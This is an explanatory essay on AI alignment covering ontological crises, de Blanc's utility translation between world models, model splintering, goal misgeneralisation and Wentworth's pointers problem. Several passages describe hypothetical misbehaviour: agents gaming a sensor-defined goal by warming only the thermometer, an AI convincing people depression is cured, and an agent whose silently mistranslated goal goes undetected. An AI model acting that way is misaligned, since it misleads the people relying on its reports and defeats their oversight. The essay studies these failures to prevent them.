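# Keeping an AI's goal on target when its world model changes: model splintering, concept extrapolation and the pointers problem

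## What happens to a goal when the agent's world model changes

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, an *ontological crisis* is the problem an agent faces when its goal refers to things that its improved world model no longer contains. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, including people and machines. Its *world model*, or *ontology*, is the set of things, properties and rules it uses to describe and predict its environment. Designers have to write goals in the terms of some world model, and world models are eventually replaced.

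People go through this too. One example, from the discussion forum LessWrong, where much of the work on this problem appeared, is a believer who loses faith in God. Aims that came from the religious worldview may stop making sense, and the person has to rebuild their preferences around the new one. Most people manage this somehow, but nobody has written down how they do it in a form that a programmer could give to a machine.

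### How a goal depends on a model

The usual way to write a goal for an artificial agent is a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. If O₀ stands for the set of states in the agent's current model, the utility function is a map U: O₀ → ℝ. To choose among actions, the agent predicts how probable each state s would be after each action a, and takes the action with the highest expected utility:

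Σ P(s | a) · U(s), summed over every state s in O₀.

A *reward function* does a similar job, but it gives a number for each step, and the agent learns to make the total large. The difference hardly matters here, since both need as input a description of the situation in the model's vocabulary.

Much of that vocabulary refers to *latent variables*, quantities that an agent infers but never directly observes. One example is another person's happiness, since a camera records only the smile. Another is the motion of air molecules, which an agent infers from a thermometer reading.

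The standard example of the problem comes from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which describes an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Suppose the region is a room and the target is 21 degrees. In classical physics, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the atoms, so the designer can write U as a calculation that averages the atoms' kinetic energies, converts the result to degrees, and subtracts points for every degree away from 21.

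Now the agent learns quantum mechanics. De Blanc points out that atoms are not clearly defined objects in the quantum picture, and that the new ontology may not refer to them at all. States in the new model, O₁, no longer list each atom's position and velocity. The agent can still work out P(s | a) for these states, and its predictions are probably better than before, but it has no U(s) to multiply the probabilities by. This differs from indifference, where the utility function gives two outcomes the same number.

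Quantum physics also has a good notion of temperature. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the alignment research podcast AXRP, the researcher Stuart Armstrong gives the modern definition of temperature as the derivative of energy with respect to entropy. That definition does not mention atoms, and a physicist could use it to repair the agent's goal. But the physicist would have to supply the repair, because U is a calculation on atomic velocities and nothing in it identifies the new quantity as the successor to the old one.

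An old concept can also have more than one successor. Armstrong identifies two direct successors to the everyday idea of temperature, the thermodynamic quantity and how hot or cold people feel. In a room, these usually move together, but they diverge when the humidity rises, because damp air can feel a good deal warmer at the same thermodynamic temperature. An owner who stores vaccines in the room wanted the thermodynamic quantity, while one who sits in it all day probably wanted the room to feel comfortable. Neither had to specify which they meant as long as the two moved together.

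Some concepts survive a change of world model better than others. According to Armstrong, energy had essentially one successor concept after relativity. The elements of Greek physics had no real successor, although some predictions people made with them still hold, such as that a stone thrown into a pond will sink. Armstrong also warns that physics may be too optimistic an example, since its concepts tend to have one clear successor, perhaps only because physicists discarded the alternatives.

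*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, gives a medical example with more at stake. Death was once defined as the heart stopping. This definition worked because a stopped heart was easy to check and the other things people meant by death came with it, such as permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient up and about the next day. A police AI trained on the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Doctors adopted brain death as the general definition and kept "clinical death" for the stopped heart. If someone learns to reconstruct brains, the definition will have to change again.

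The goal fails differently here than it did in the room. "The heart has stopped" is still well defined and true in the operating theatre, but it has lost its *referent*, the thing in the world that the concept was meant to be about. In practice this may well be the more dangerous failure, because the police AI has a clear instruction and makes arrests, while an agent with no utilities has nothing to act on.

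Franklin and colleagues attribute the problem to how concepts are built. They argue that every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of correlated features rather than to anything fundamental, so it can always fail if those features stop occurring together. This claim is sweeping and may have exceptions in physics, but it fits the concept of death very well.

One way to keep a goal meaningful when the world model changes is to define it purely on the agent's percepts, the raw sequence of its sensor readings. The set of possible readings stays the same whatever physics the agent comes to believe. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universally capable agent, works this way, maximising the values that arrive on a reward channel. For the room, the goal becomes "keep the thermometer reading 21", which still makes sense after the agent learns quantum mechanics, but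 the agent can achieve it by warming only the thermometer. De Blanc considers this approach and rejects it because builders care about changes in the environment, the signal is only a proxy for those changes, and an agent that pursues the signal may learn to manipulate it. He proposes instead to translate the utility function by matching the states of the old model to those of the new one.

### New inputs and new ontologies

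The two examples also differ in what changed, a distinction that much of the literature blurs. In the room, everything outside the agent stayed the same, including the thermometer readings, but the agent can now represent things it could not represent before and has stopped representing others. This is an *ontology change*. In the hospital, surgeons brought a new kind of patient into the world. A police AI could have had every concept it needed to describe that patient (heart stopped on Monday, walking on Tuesday) but never have met the combination, so its inputs were new even though its model had not changed.

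Franklin and colleagues use the term *model splintering* in two senses. In their account of the heart example, it means a change in the environment so large that old definitions no longer hold. A few paragraphs later, it means the problems that arise when an AI system moves from one imperfect model to another.

Koen Holtman, a computing scientist who proposed safety mechanisms for advanced AI in *Counterfactual Planning* (2021), objected to this merger in a comment on Armstrong's original post about splintering. His example is a classifier that sorts small colour pictures into cats and dogs. Its trainers show it only black cats and white dogs, all correctly labelled, and it learns to go by the colour of the animal. After training, they show it white cats, black dogs, and cats that look a bit like pandas. It gets them wrong, even though its model still has the same features and probabilities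 as when training ended. Machine-learning researchers call such a system *out of distribution*, meaning that its inputs no longer resemble its training data. Holtman sees this as something that happens to a system, whereas in splintering the system upsets its own goal by revising its model. He also allowed that splintering could be seen as one phenomenon with two possible causes.

Armstrong replied by asking why the distinction mattered, since insights about one situation may well apply to the other. Holtman answered that the two problems are prevented in different ways. An engineer can keep a system from landing out of distribution by improving its surroundings or having it detect when they drift away from the training data, but keeping a system from upsetting its own goal requires building something into the learning process. He agreed that once the damage is done, the remedies might be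 much the same, and switching the agent off is one of them.

His own preventive measure was close to the one de Blanc had rejected. He suggested that the reward function refer only to sensor readings and motor commands, and that every later version of the model keep those terms. This stops the goal from becoming undefined, but it does not stop the agent from warming the thermometer, so de Blanc's objection to it as a complete answer still stands.

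Holtman himself observed that the line between the two events is also less clear than the cats and dogs example suggests. In most neural networks the listed features never change, because all the learning happens in the numerical parameters. One can describe any learning system as having a fixed set of features and treat every change as a change in its probabilities. For example, if further training leads an image network to represent fur and ear shape where it had represented only colour, someone who looks inside it will find a substantial ontology change, while someone who describes it by its input pixels will find none. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong puts all such cases on a continuum, with ontology changes at one end and the question of whether a car painted a new colour is still a car at the other. Holtman remained unconvinced that the broad framing added much. He later remarked that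 the definition of concept extrapolation, Armstrong's name for extending a concept safely beyond the setting where it was learned, read to him like the older problem of making systems robust when their data change.

Armstrong is probably right that remedies will overlap, but the distinction between new inputs and a changed world model still matters when judging evidence. An experiment with white cats tests how a system handles new inputs. It is only indirect evidence about an agent whose world model has just dropped the concept of an atom, and a method could do well on the cats without helping that agent.

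*Goal misgeneralisation* is the competent pursuit, in a new setting, of a goal that matched the intended one only during training. It arises mostly from new inputs. Franklin and colleagues, who take the term from a 2022 paper by Rohin Shah and others, attribute it to training on too narrow a range of situations, from which the agent learns correlations that its designers did not want. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. Agents that had always found the coin at the far right learned to run right, and ignored the coin when experimenters moved it. This is not an ontological crisis, because the agent's goal stays well defined throughout. The goal was wrong from the start, but experimenters could not have detected this from the training levels.

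### Whether a goal can stay fixed

The *orthogonality thesis*, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. People often use it to argue that a very capable AI need not have humane aims. A further question is whether an agent that becomes intelligent by learning can keep the goal it started with.

Armstrong describes a gain in capability as a change, and presumably an improvement, in the agent's world model. On this view, every gain in capability could also break the goal. If the model changes while the goal keeps its naive original definition, he expects the result to "go hideously wrong". He connects this with alignment researcher Nate Soares's worry that at some point capabilities will carry over to new situations much more easily than values do.

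It is unclear what "the same goal" would mean across such a step. Suppose two agents start with the instruction about the room and both learn better physics. One ends up regulating thermodynamic temperature and the other regulating felt warmth. Each new goal agrees with the old one in every situation where the two quantities went together, so each agent has some claim to have kept its goal, but they will set the heating differently on a humid day. A plan to give an agent a goal and let it learn is therefore incomplete until someone specifies how the goal should carry over as the agent's world model changes. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, since either goal can go with any amount of intelligence, and it gives no reason to hope that smarter agents drift towards better goals.

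LessWrong lists several things that could happen if nobody specifies how an agent's goal should carry over to its new world model. The agent could keep using its old preferences, which in the worst case threatens human survival. It could lose all ability to comprehend the world and so pose no threat. Or it could re-evaluate its preferences and arrive at unfriendly ones, perhaps without anyone noticing until something goes wrong. The harmless outcome seems the least likely of these. In de Blanc's example, the agent comprehends the world better after the change but has no way to rank the outcomes it foresees.

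### Three tasks

Proposals for handling these changes divide the work into three tasks, and few attempt all three. One task is to choose the *alignment target*, the goal or values the system is supposed to have. For the police AI, this means deciding what people wanted from the concept of death, which was presumably something about the permanent loss of a person and not about the heart. Doctors, legislators and families have argued over that for decades, and better machine learning would not settle it.

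When the world model changes, the goal's target has to be identified in the new model. A system that describes patients in terms of neurons and blood chemistry, for example, may have no variable that corresponds to the loss of a person, or it may be unclear which one does. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests extending a definition using *meta-preferences*, which are people's preferences about how their own values should develop. Its examples include consistency, simplicity and analogy with other values.

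Meta-preferences can themselves support several extensions of the goal. When they do, the same proposal is for the AI to take a conservative mix of those extensions and accept that it will never "learn" anything more about which is right. This is the task of acting while the goal's meaning is unclear, and the AI can begin it before finishing the other two tasks. For example, a police AI that cannot tell whether the patient on the table counts as dead can still leave the surgeon alone and ask someone.

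## Translating the goal by matching two models

De Blanc wants a program to find the old goal's target in the new model without asking anyone what the goal was for. He reasons that the old and new models describe the same reality, so each should resemble that reality and therefore the other. If a program can work out which new states correspond to which old ones, it can transfer the old states' utilities to the new ones. He had already ruled out defining the goal on sensor readings because the agent may learn to manipulate them.

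### How the method works

De Blanc uses *finite-state models*, which have a finite list of hidden states that the agent never observes directly. At each time step the agent performs an action, the model moves to a state with some probability, and that state produces a sensor reading.

A few matrices, or tables of numbers, specify the whole model. Each action x has a *transition matrix*, Tˣ, whose column for a given state lists the probability of each possible next state if the agent does x there. The *output matrix*, A, lists the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model O₀ and the new model O₁ have their own matrices, but de Blanc assumes that they share the same actions and possible readings.

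The translation is a function φ from new states to old ones. This may look backwards, but the agent only has utilities for old states, so it has to start from a new state and find the old one it corresponds to. The function is *stochastic*, which means that φ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The new utility is then an average of old utilities:

U′(s₁) = Σ φ(s₀ | s₁) · U(s₀), summed over every old state s₀.

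Mathematicians write this as U ∘ φ, or "U composed with φ".

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are *isomorphic*, meaning they have the same structure under different labels, φ should match the labels up. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly do that. The third requirement is the one that matters in practice, because an agent has no reason to replace its model with one that has the same structure.

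To define "nearly", he borrows the idea of *bisimulation* from computer science, in which each of two systems can simulate the other. This needs a second map from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. Suppose the agent is in some new state and wants to predict the result of action x. It can use the new model directly, or it can translate the state into the old model with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. If the maps are good, both methods give nearly the same prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of sensor readings should also match.

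The measure of disagreement is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i)), summed over every outcome i.

This is zero when P and Q are the same. It grows as Q gives less probability to things that happen under P, and becomes infinite if Q rules one of them out. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. The program then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

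Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where both sums run over the actions x. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes clash. This version follows his description in words.)

### Four squares become five

De Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end. Its sensor has three readings: left end, right end, and neither. The goal is to stand at the right end, so the utilities of the squares, from left to right, are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then the agent learns that the corridor has five squares.

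His program looks for φ by *hill-climbing*: it starts from random values, makes small changes and keeps the ones that help. This found several *local optima*, solutions that no small change improves but that may not be the best available. The best of 10 runs gave these maps and utilities:

| New square | Old square under φ | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
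| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc allows that someone could conceivably want it to stop one step short, because the corridor is longer than in its original model.

This is an easy test because the right end has its own sensor reading. The sensor terms almost determine the match, and a goal defined on the sensor would have led to the same square. A goal about one of the inner squares would be harder. If the agent had wanted old square 2, the old utilities would have been 0, 1, 0 and 0. The same φ turns these into 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, so the agent would head for new square 2 and count the middle square as about half as good. That is right if the owner wanted the agent somewhere in the left part of the corridor but wrong if the owner wanted it exactly one step from the left wall, and neither model contains information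 about which the owner wanted.

The maps are also less accurate than de Blanc suggests. He observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting information. This is true of the two end squares, but translating the new middle square to the old model and back recovers it with a probability of only 0.276. An agent that steps right from new square 2 is certain to reach square 3, but predicting that step through the old model gives square 3 a probability of 0.283 and square 4 a probability of 0.715.

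Bayesian Investor's blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) objects that discussions of the subject tend to use cases where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. The corridor example is one such case. It shows that the procedure can recover an answer everyone already had, but it gives little evidence about cases where people are unsure.

### How a good match can hide an ambiguity

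Because U′ is an average of old utilities, it gives every new state a number. This solves the problem de Blanc began with, that the agent cannot rank outcomes, but it also means the agent never finds out that its goal has become ambiguous.

Suppose the corridor has four positions after all, but the right end is really two places, a loading bay and a cupboard. The programmers give the agent the better floor plan. When the agent steps right from the third position, it ends up in one or the other with equal probability. Both places produce the right-end reading. From either, stepping left takes the agent back to the third position, and stepping right leaves it where it is. The agent carries parcels, and the owner only ever wanted them in the loading bay, but the goal couldn't specify this because the old model had a single state for both places.

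The best φ maps both places to the old right end, because putting any probability on an inner square would give the wrong prediction for the sensor. Both places therefore get a utility of 1, so the agent leaves about half its parcels in the cupboard and has no reason to move them.

The criterion's score also does not reveal that the goal has been lost. If φ⁻¹ splits the old right end evenly between the bay and the cupboard, almost everything matches exactly. The only mismatch occurs when an agent in the bay or the cupboard steps right. The agent stays where it is, but a prediction made by way of the old model cannot tell which of the two places that is. Each of these two cases adds log 2 to the total, which comes to about 1.4 in natural logarithms. The same calculation gives about 6.9 for the maps that de Blanc reported for his five-square corridor. The two pairs of models are the same size,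 so by his measure the translation that loses the goal is a much better match.

If the agent asked for help whenever φ was spread over several old states, it would ask in the wrong cases. In de Blanc's corridor, it would ask about the middle square, where the answer doesn't matter because both candidate old states have a utility of 0. It would not ask about the bay or the cupboard, because for each of them φ gives all the probability to one old state. Asking whenever two new states share an old one would produce too many questions, since a finer model splits nearly every old state, usually in ways that nobody cares about. The agent needs to detect splits that matter to the goal, which is roughly what Armstrong's idea of splintering is meant to capture.

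The averaging has two other odd effects. No new state can have a higher utility than the best old state or a lower one than the worst, so an agent that discovers a hazard more serious than any in its old model will underrate it. A finer model can also make utility rise in steps where it should rise smoothly. Suppose an agent wants to be as far right as possible, and each of its four squares turns out to be ten tiles long. If φ sends each tile to the square that contains it, the agent assigns the same utility to all of the last ten tiles and may stop on the first of them. A stochastic φ can make the steps more gradual. In the five-square corridor, old utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, which looks sensible only to someone who already thinks that the utilities should rise smoothly.

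Old categories also split in real science. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page from an online reference project started by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent then learns about neutrons and finds that carbon comes in several kinds. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, which raises the question of whether diamond made of it counts.

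Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person in the sense that matters morally. We might know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about it. Any rule that redefines "person" in terms of brain parts will contain a decision about chimpanzees, even if nobody intended one. This includes a rule based on a structural match. If the match maps a chimpanzee's brain to the old state "person" with a probability of 0.6, a statistical fit will have led the agent to value chimpanzees at a fixed level between persons and the other candidate.

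Arbital recommends that an agent with several possible matches ask its programmers, and advises against optimising for a probabilistic mix of the matches. U ∘ φ is such a mix. Arbital also acknowledges that the agent's idea of a programmer may refer to things its new model no longer contains, which would make the advice to ask them hard to follow.

A failed translation is more dangerous when people can't easily detect it. Armstrong ranked the possible results of such a failure in 2011, as Pärnpuu reports in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu. He considered an AI that can no longer comprehend the world harmless. He rated the danger low if the utility function is so scrambled that the AI cannot influence its value, and very high if the AI can influence the scrambled value, although people may notice the change.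 He gave his worst rating, "maximal", to a utility function that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because that change is hard to detect. He rated a little noise slightly better, since some of the precautions built into the original goal may still work.

On this ranking, a nearly correct translation is worse than an absurd one. The parcel robot's translation is nearly correct. Half its deliveries are right, its utility is at the maximum, and the owner learns of the mistake by opening the cupboard. Translation by structure seems especially prone to errors like this, because it selects the new goal that changes the old pattern least. However, the low rating for an AI that cannot influence its utility seems optimistic, because such an AI may still act on the small chance that its calculations are wrong, and it could do a lot of harm in the process.

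### Objections and later work

De Blanc presented the method as a starting point. He describes it as ad hoc and limited to one class of models, and says the computation becomes intractable for large models. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different sizes, and agents whose sensors or motors change. In practice, he expects programmers to specify a family of possible ontologies and translate the utility function into all of them before they turn the agent on. This would avoid a crisis while the agent is running, but only if the family includes the model the agent adopts.

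A LessWrong thread from 2011, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, contains two early objections. One commenter thought that changing ontologies raised so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". The parcel robot example supports this view, since better optimisation would not help the robot. The other commenter asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric, since D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ, and whether an agent that used it could behave erratically as it moved between ontologies.

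This second worry is partly mistaken. The full criterion adds up terms in both directions, so the total stays the same if the two models swap places and φ swaps with φ⁻¹. But something close to the commenter's fear does happen when we translate the goal of the agent that wanted old square 2 into the five-square model and back. Old square 2 is then worth about 0.85 instead of 1, and old square 3 is worth about 0.14 instead of 0. An agent that changes its model many times could gradually lose its goal, even if it ended up with its original model.

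De Blanc's method also relies more than it seems to on the two models sharing sensors and motors. A corridor looks the same from either end, so the agent can tell left from right only because both models use the same two actions and the same three readings. Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, tested whether one simulated robot could imitate another with a different body without such shared labels, using a single demonstration and no external reward. Their method measures how far apart the expert's states and actions are from each other, and trains the imitator to produce behaviour with the same pattern of distances. The two robots' state spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

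Fickinger and colleagues proved that if the two robots' worlds match exactly under some relabelling that preserves distances, the method finds the best behaviour *up to isometry*, meaning either the best behaviour or another with the same internal distances, such as a mirror image. In a maze and its reflection, this ambiguity did no harm, because every behaviour with the right distances was also optimal. The method also worked between a swinging pendulum and a pole on a cart. But when a two-legged walker imitated a running cheetah, it learned to run forwards or backwards depending on the random seed. This is indirect evidence about de Blanc's method, which translates a utility function rather than copying behaviour. Running backwards fits the demonstration's structure as well as running forwards does, so a better search for structure would not remove the tie.

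*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* mentions de Blanc's problem and avoids the need for translation by using rewards that have a meaning in every ontology. It identifies a state with the observations that would follow from it under every possible course of action, and attaches the reward to those observations rather than to the agent's actual sensor readings. In one example, an agent makes paperclips inside a box with a shutter. Opening the shutter ruins the paperclips, so the agent has to keep it closed, and it is rewarded for what it would see if it looked. The post proves that for any reward of this type, the agent can carry out some experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward.

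The drawback is that two states with no observable difference must have the same reward. If none of the robot's possible experiments could distinguish the bay from the cupboard, this approach would treat them alike, and the owner would have to fit a better sensor. Someone also has to write the reward in terms of possible observations. The post says it would be interesting to know how to obtain such a reward from one defined in a single ontology, which is de Blanc's problem again.

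*Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on agents that revise their beliefs about cause and effect, starts from a stronger assumption. It treats utility as a special variable in the causal model, and calls it reasonable, though not essential, to assume that the agent can always determine the variable's value. Such an agent can revise its causal beliefs and still know how well it is doing. The room-heating agent in de Blanc's original example has no such variable, because its utility was calculated from atoms.

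Armstrong later tried to describe changes of model mathematically. He describes a model by a set of features and a partial probability distribution over the worlds that those features can describe, and links two models with a relation that lists which worlds are compatible. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, by a mathematician who specialises in such structures, argues that the links are the weak point because they record only whether worlds are compatible, while the models deal in probabilities. The paper suggests using a joint distribution over both sets of features, from which one could recover each model. That would bring the links closer to de Blanc's stochastic maps. The mathematician was "certain" that nobody had yet identified the right class of links, and without one it is hard to prove that any procedure for updating a model is safe.

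Different changes of model may also need different kinds of link. Pärnpuu credits de Blanc with being the first to define the problem, and found that little formal work had followed, but argues that it is really several problems. In the easiest cases, a *bridge law* connects the old concept to a new one, as in the molecular theory of heat. In others, many different physical states can realise one concept, as with pain in humans and chimpanzees. In the hardest, the two models are incommensurable. De Blanc's method treats all these cases the same way. The probabilities in each column of φ have to add up to one, so even a new state with no counterpart in the old model gets matched to something.

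A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that the problem should arise in this form. The commenter argues that writing a goal directly into a hand-built ontology would fail for other reasons, and that the diamond example only makes it look attractive. A capable agent would instead have learned what "programmer" or "diamond" means from experience, and the same learning would update its beliefs about what the word refers to when its physics changed. This is plausible for words that people use consistently, and the agent would not have to match whole models state by state. But it would help the parcel robot only if the robot had learned what the owner meant by "the right end", and the owner's concept may never have distinguished the bay from the cupboard.

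## The pointers problem: what a person's concepts refer to

De Blanc's program could match two models because it had both written out as tables. An AI that works for a person has only its own model, because the person's model is in their head, where neither the AI nor its designers can read it directly. Yet the person's goals only make sense in the terms of that person's model. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the main conceptual barrier to alignment was saying what those terms refer to.

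He starts from two claims that are hard to deny. The first is that people value the actual state of the world rather than their impression of it. A parent who wants their child to be happy at school would not be satisfied if the child only pretended to be. The second is that the things people value, such as happiness, trees and other people, are latent variables in their own world models. People valued these things long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so their values can't take a complete physical description of the world as input. Some of these variables may not correspond to anything in the world.

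The two claims are hard to combine. "The child is actually happy" seems to be about something outside the parent's model, but "happy" gets its meaning from that model. Wentworth calls talk of values "actually being satisfied" a type error, a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input. The *pointers problem* is to find which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. He took the name from earlier posts by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. The name fits because a person's latent variables feel to that person like pointers to real objects.

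### An agent that never learns its own utility

Wentworth replaces the person with an ideal reasoner, so that none of the difficulty comes from human irrationality. The agent's world model is a causal graph, which is a set of variables X with arrows running from causes to effects. The agent has a utility function u(X) and takes the action a with the highest value of

E[u(X) | do(a)].

This is expected utility again, calculated with the agent's own model. The "do" means that the agent sets a rather than just observing it.

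Most of the variables in X are latent, and even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. The agent may therefore never learn how much utility it got. In a later review of his own post, Wentworth gives the example of someone who pays to have their name etched on a plaque and sent out of the solar system. If the engineers leave the name off, the customer may never find out but still didn't get what they paid for.

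A model of the whole world would not fit in the agent's head, so Wentworth has it use *lazy evaluation*. The agent stores rules for generating variables and computes only the ones it needs, much as a program can store an endless list by storing the rule for the next item. Utility works the same way. Suppose u is a sum with one term for each person's happiness:

u(X) = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ).

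If two actions differ only in their effect on person 3, the agent can compare them by computing f₃ and ignoring everyone else. It can therefore care about a stranger in Mumbai without thinking about that stranger. In a comment on a later post by Demski, Wentworth suggests that people probably never evaluate their values, and only compare actions whose effects differ in fairly simple ways.

An AI that tries to maximise u for this agent could use the agent's model or its own. The agent's model contains all of u's inputs, but if the AI uses it, the AI's predictions will contain all the agent's mistakes. The AI's own model predicts well but may lack the inputs needed to evaluate u. Improving the AI's model doesn't help, because u's inputs come from the human's model, which the designers can't choose.

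Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) illustrates this with depression. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep. According to Demski, many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. The hidden condition is still a useful simplification because it reduces the number of probabilities a model needs. A model needs 31 probabilities to describe every possible pattern among five symptoms, each present or absent, but only 11 if one hidden yes-or-no variable accounts for all the correlations.

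But the hidden variable also adds a fact about each patient, since two patients with the same five symptoms can differ in whether they are depressed. In the model with linked symptoms, there is no fact beyond the symptoms. Suppose people want to eliminate depression, and an AI understands the links in detail but has no variable for the condition. If it adopts the human model, it will treat patients less well than it could. If it keeps its own, it has to decide what counts as success, and it could wrongly settle on convincing everyone that depression has been cured.

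### Four cases

The AI might try to learn u by showing the person pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In Wentworth's example, one world has a genocide in a little-known country. None of the pictures from that world show it, so the person ranks it about as high as a similar world without the genocide. Pictures from other worlds include news photos of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news.

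This method assumes that the person's estimate of u is a good enough substitute for u. It fails because the pictures don't determine the latent variables that u depends on. More attentive people would help only up to a point, because nobody can inspect a whole world. An AI that searches hard for highly ranked worlds will therefore tend to find ones that people have ranked too high.

Wentworth points out that this diagnosis already assumes an answer to the pointers problem, because an estimate can only be wrong if there is a true value. It is easy to accept that a true value exists for a genocide, but he also considers a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, the assumption that every latent variable has a referent fails, and more evidence about the world will not supply the missing referent.

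A natural way to prevent the hidden genocide is to have the person rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures. The person then judges each action by E[u(X) | do(a)] in their own model. This works if they can calculate the consequences, their model predicts accurately, and it can represent the action, but each of these assumptions can fail. For the last, Wentworth gives the example of genetic engineering, which might not fit into a premodern thinker's world model. Accuracy is also hard to define. People usually judge a model by how well it predicts what they observe, but here it has to be right about latent variables, and it's unclear what that would mean for a variable such as ghosts.

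The AI could instead infer the person's values from what they do. This assumes that choices reveal everything a person values, but they don't reveal how much the person values strangers they will never meet. If none of the person's choices affect a stranger, the term for that stranger in u never influences anything the AI can see.

The same gap exists for people the person does meet. A reply under Wentworth's post shows this by splitting the variables into observations o, actions a and latent variables L, and averaging over L to get a new utility function:

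u′(o, a) = E[u(o, a, L) | o, do(a)].

An agent that maximises u′ behaves exactly like one that maximises u, although u′ depends only on observations and actions. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether the parent at the school gate cares about happiness or about signs of happiness. The difference starts to matter when an AI takes over the goal, because the AI can take actions that u′ was never meant to cover, and it may find easier ways to produce the signs.

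### Errors and wrong answers

Wentworth wants a procedure that takes a latent variable and determines what, if anything, it corresponds to. The result has to be something an AI can use as an input to a utility function. He expects this to work for many concepts. "Tree", for example, refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one. An alien with a very different world model could notice the same pattern and use it to make predictions. How often this happens depends on whether different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts, which Wentworth calls natural abstractions.

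For a concept like "ghost", Wentworth wants the procedure to return an explicit error rather than a wrong answer. An AI that receives an error can stop or ask. De Blanc's φ finds a match for every state, so it never prompts the AI to do either. Wentworth's cases don't include a concept with two referents, like the parcel robot's "right end". For such a concept, the procedure would have to return both referents or an error.

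In a comment on Wentworth's post, Demski doubts that matching models is the right aim, arguing that people have preferences about how to handle a mismatch, so nobody should impose a solution from outside. Suppose an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, and the person it works for does not trust that belief. Even with a perfect copy of the person's utility function, the AI will make plans that the person has good reason to reject. If the person does trust the AI's way of forming beliefs, an AI that starts from the person's *prior* (their beliefs before seeing the evidence) will trust it too. Demski concludes that the AI loses nothing by using the prior, and that learning it is as much a part of alignment as learning values.

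Demski reports strong pushback from people who object that human beliefs are a mess. He answers that the AI should use the prior that people would endorse on reflection, rather than one extracted from their brains or behaviour. It would include the ways people endorse revising their concepts. People have plenty of practice at such revision, because things they value often turn out not to be part of the real world.

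In a later post, Demski turns this into a test that a person could apply without understanding the AI's model. Someone who can't follow the new account of depression might still trust a psychiatrist who won a Nobel prize for it, and might trust that psychiatrist's diagnosis over their own. In the same way, people can have beliefs about whether an AI's estimate of a latent variable tracks the truth. The AI should use models that people believe track the things they care about. Agreement between the AI's estimate and the person's own can't be the target, because the AI could achieve it by fooling the person. Wentworth replied that he had reached a similar view.

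Demski also reworks the ghost example, which had confused some readers because, if there are no ghosts, there seems to be nobody to make happy and so no problem. In the new version, nearly everyone in a society tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and explains honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by what the ghosts want. Then they learn that there are no ghosts. They could keep the values and drop the explanation. They could keep only what they never justified by ghosts, such as pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they could try to work out which values the belief in ghosts had distorted. An AI might be able to predict which of these a person would choose, but the person may not trust their own first reaction, so a correct prediction would not settle what the AI should do.

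One commenter replied that few of a person's values depend on any single variable, so most people would go on protecting their families whatever they learned about ghosts. This is probably true of ghosts, but Demski worries more broadly that hardly anything people value is real in a reductionist sense, so an AI could predict the world very well with quite different concepts. Many of the variables that people's values depend on could then disappear together.

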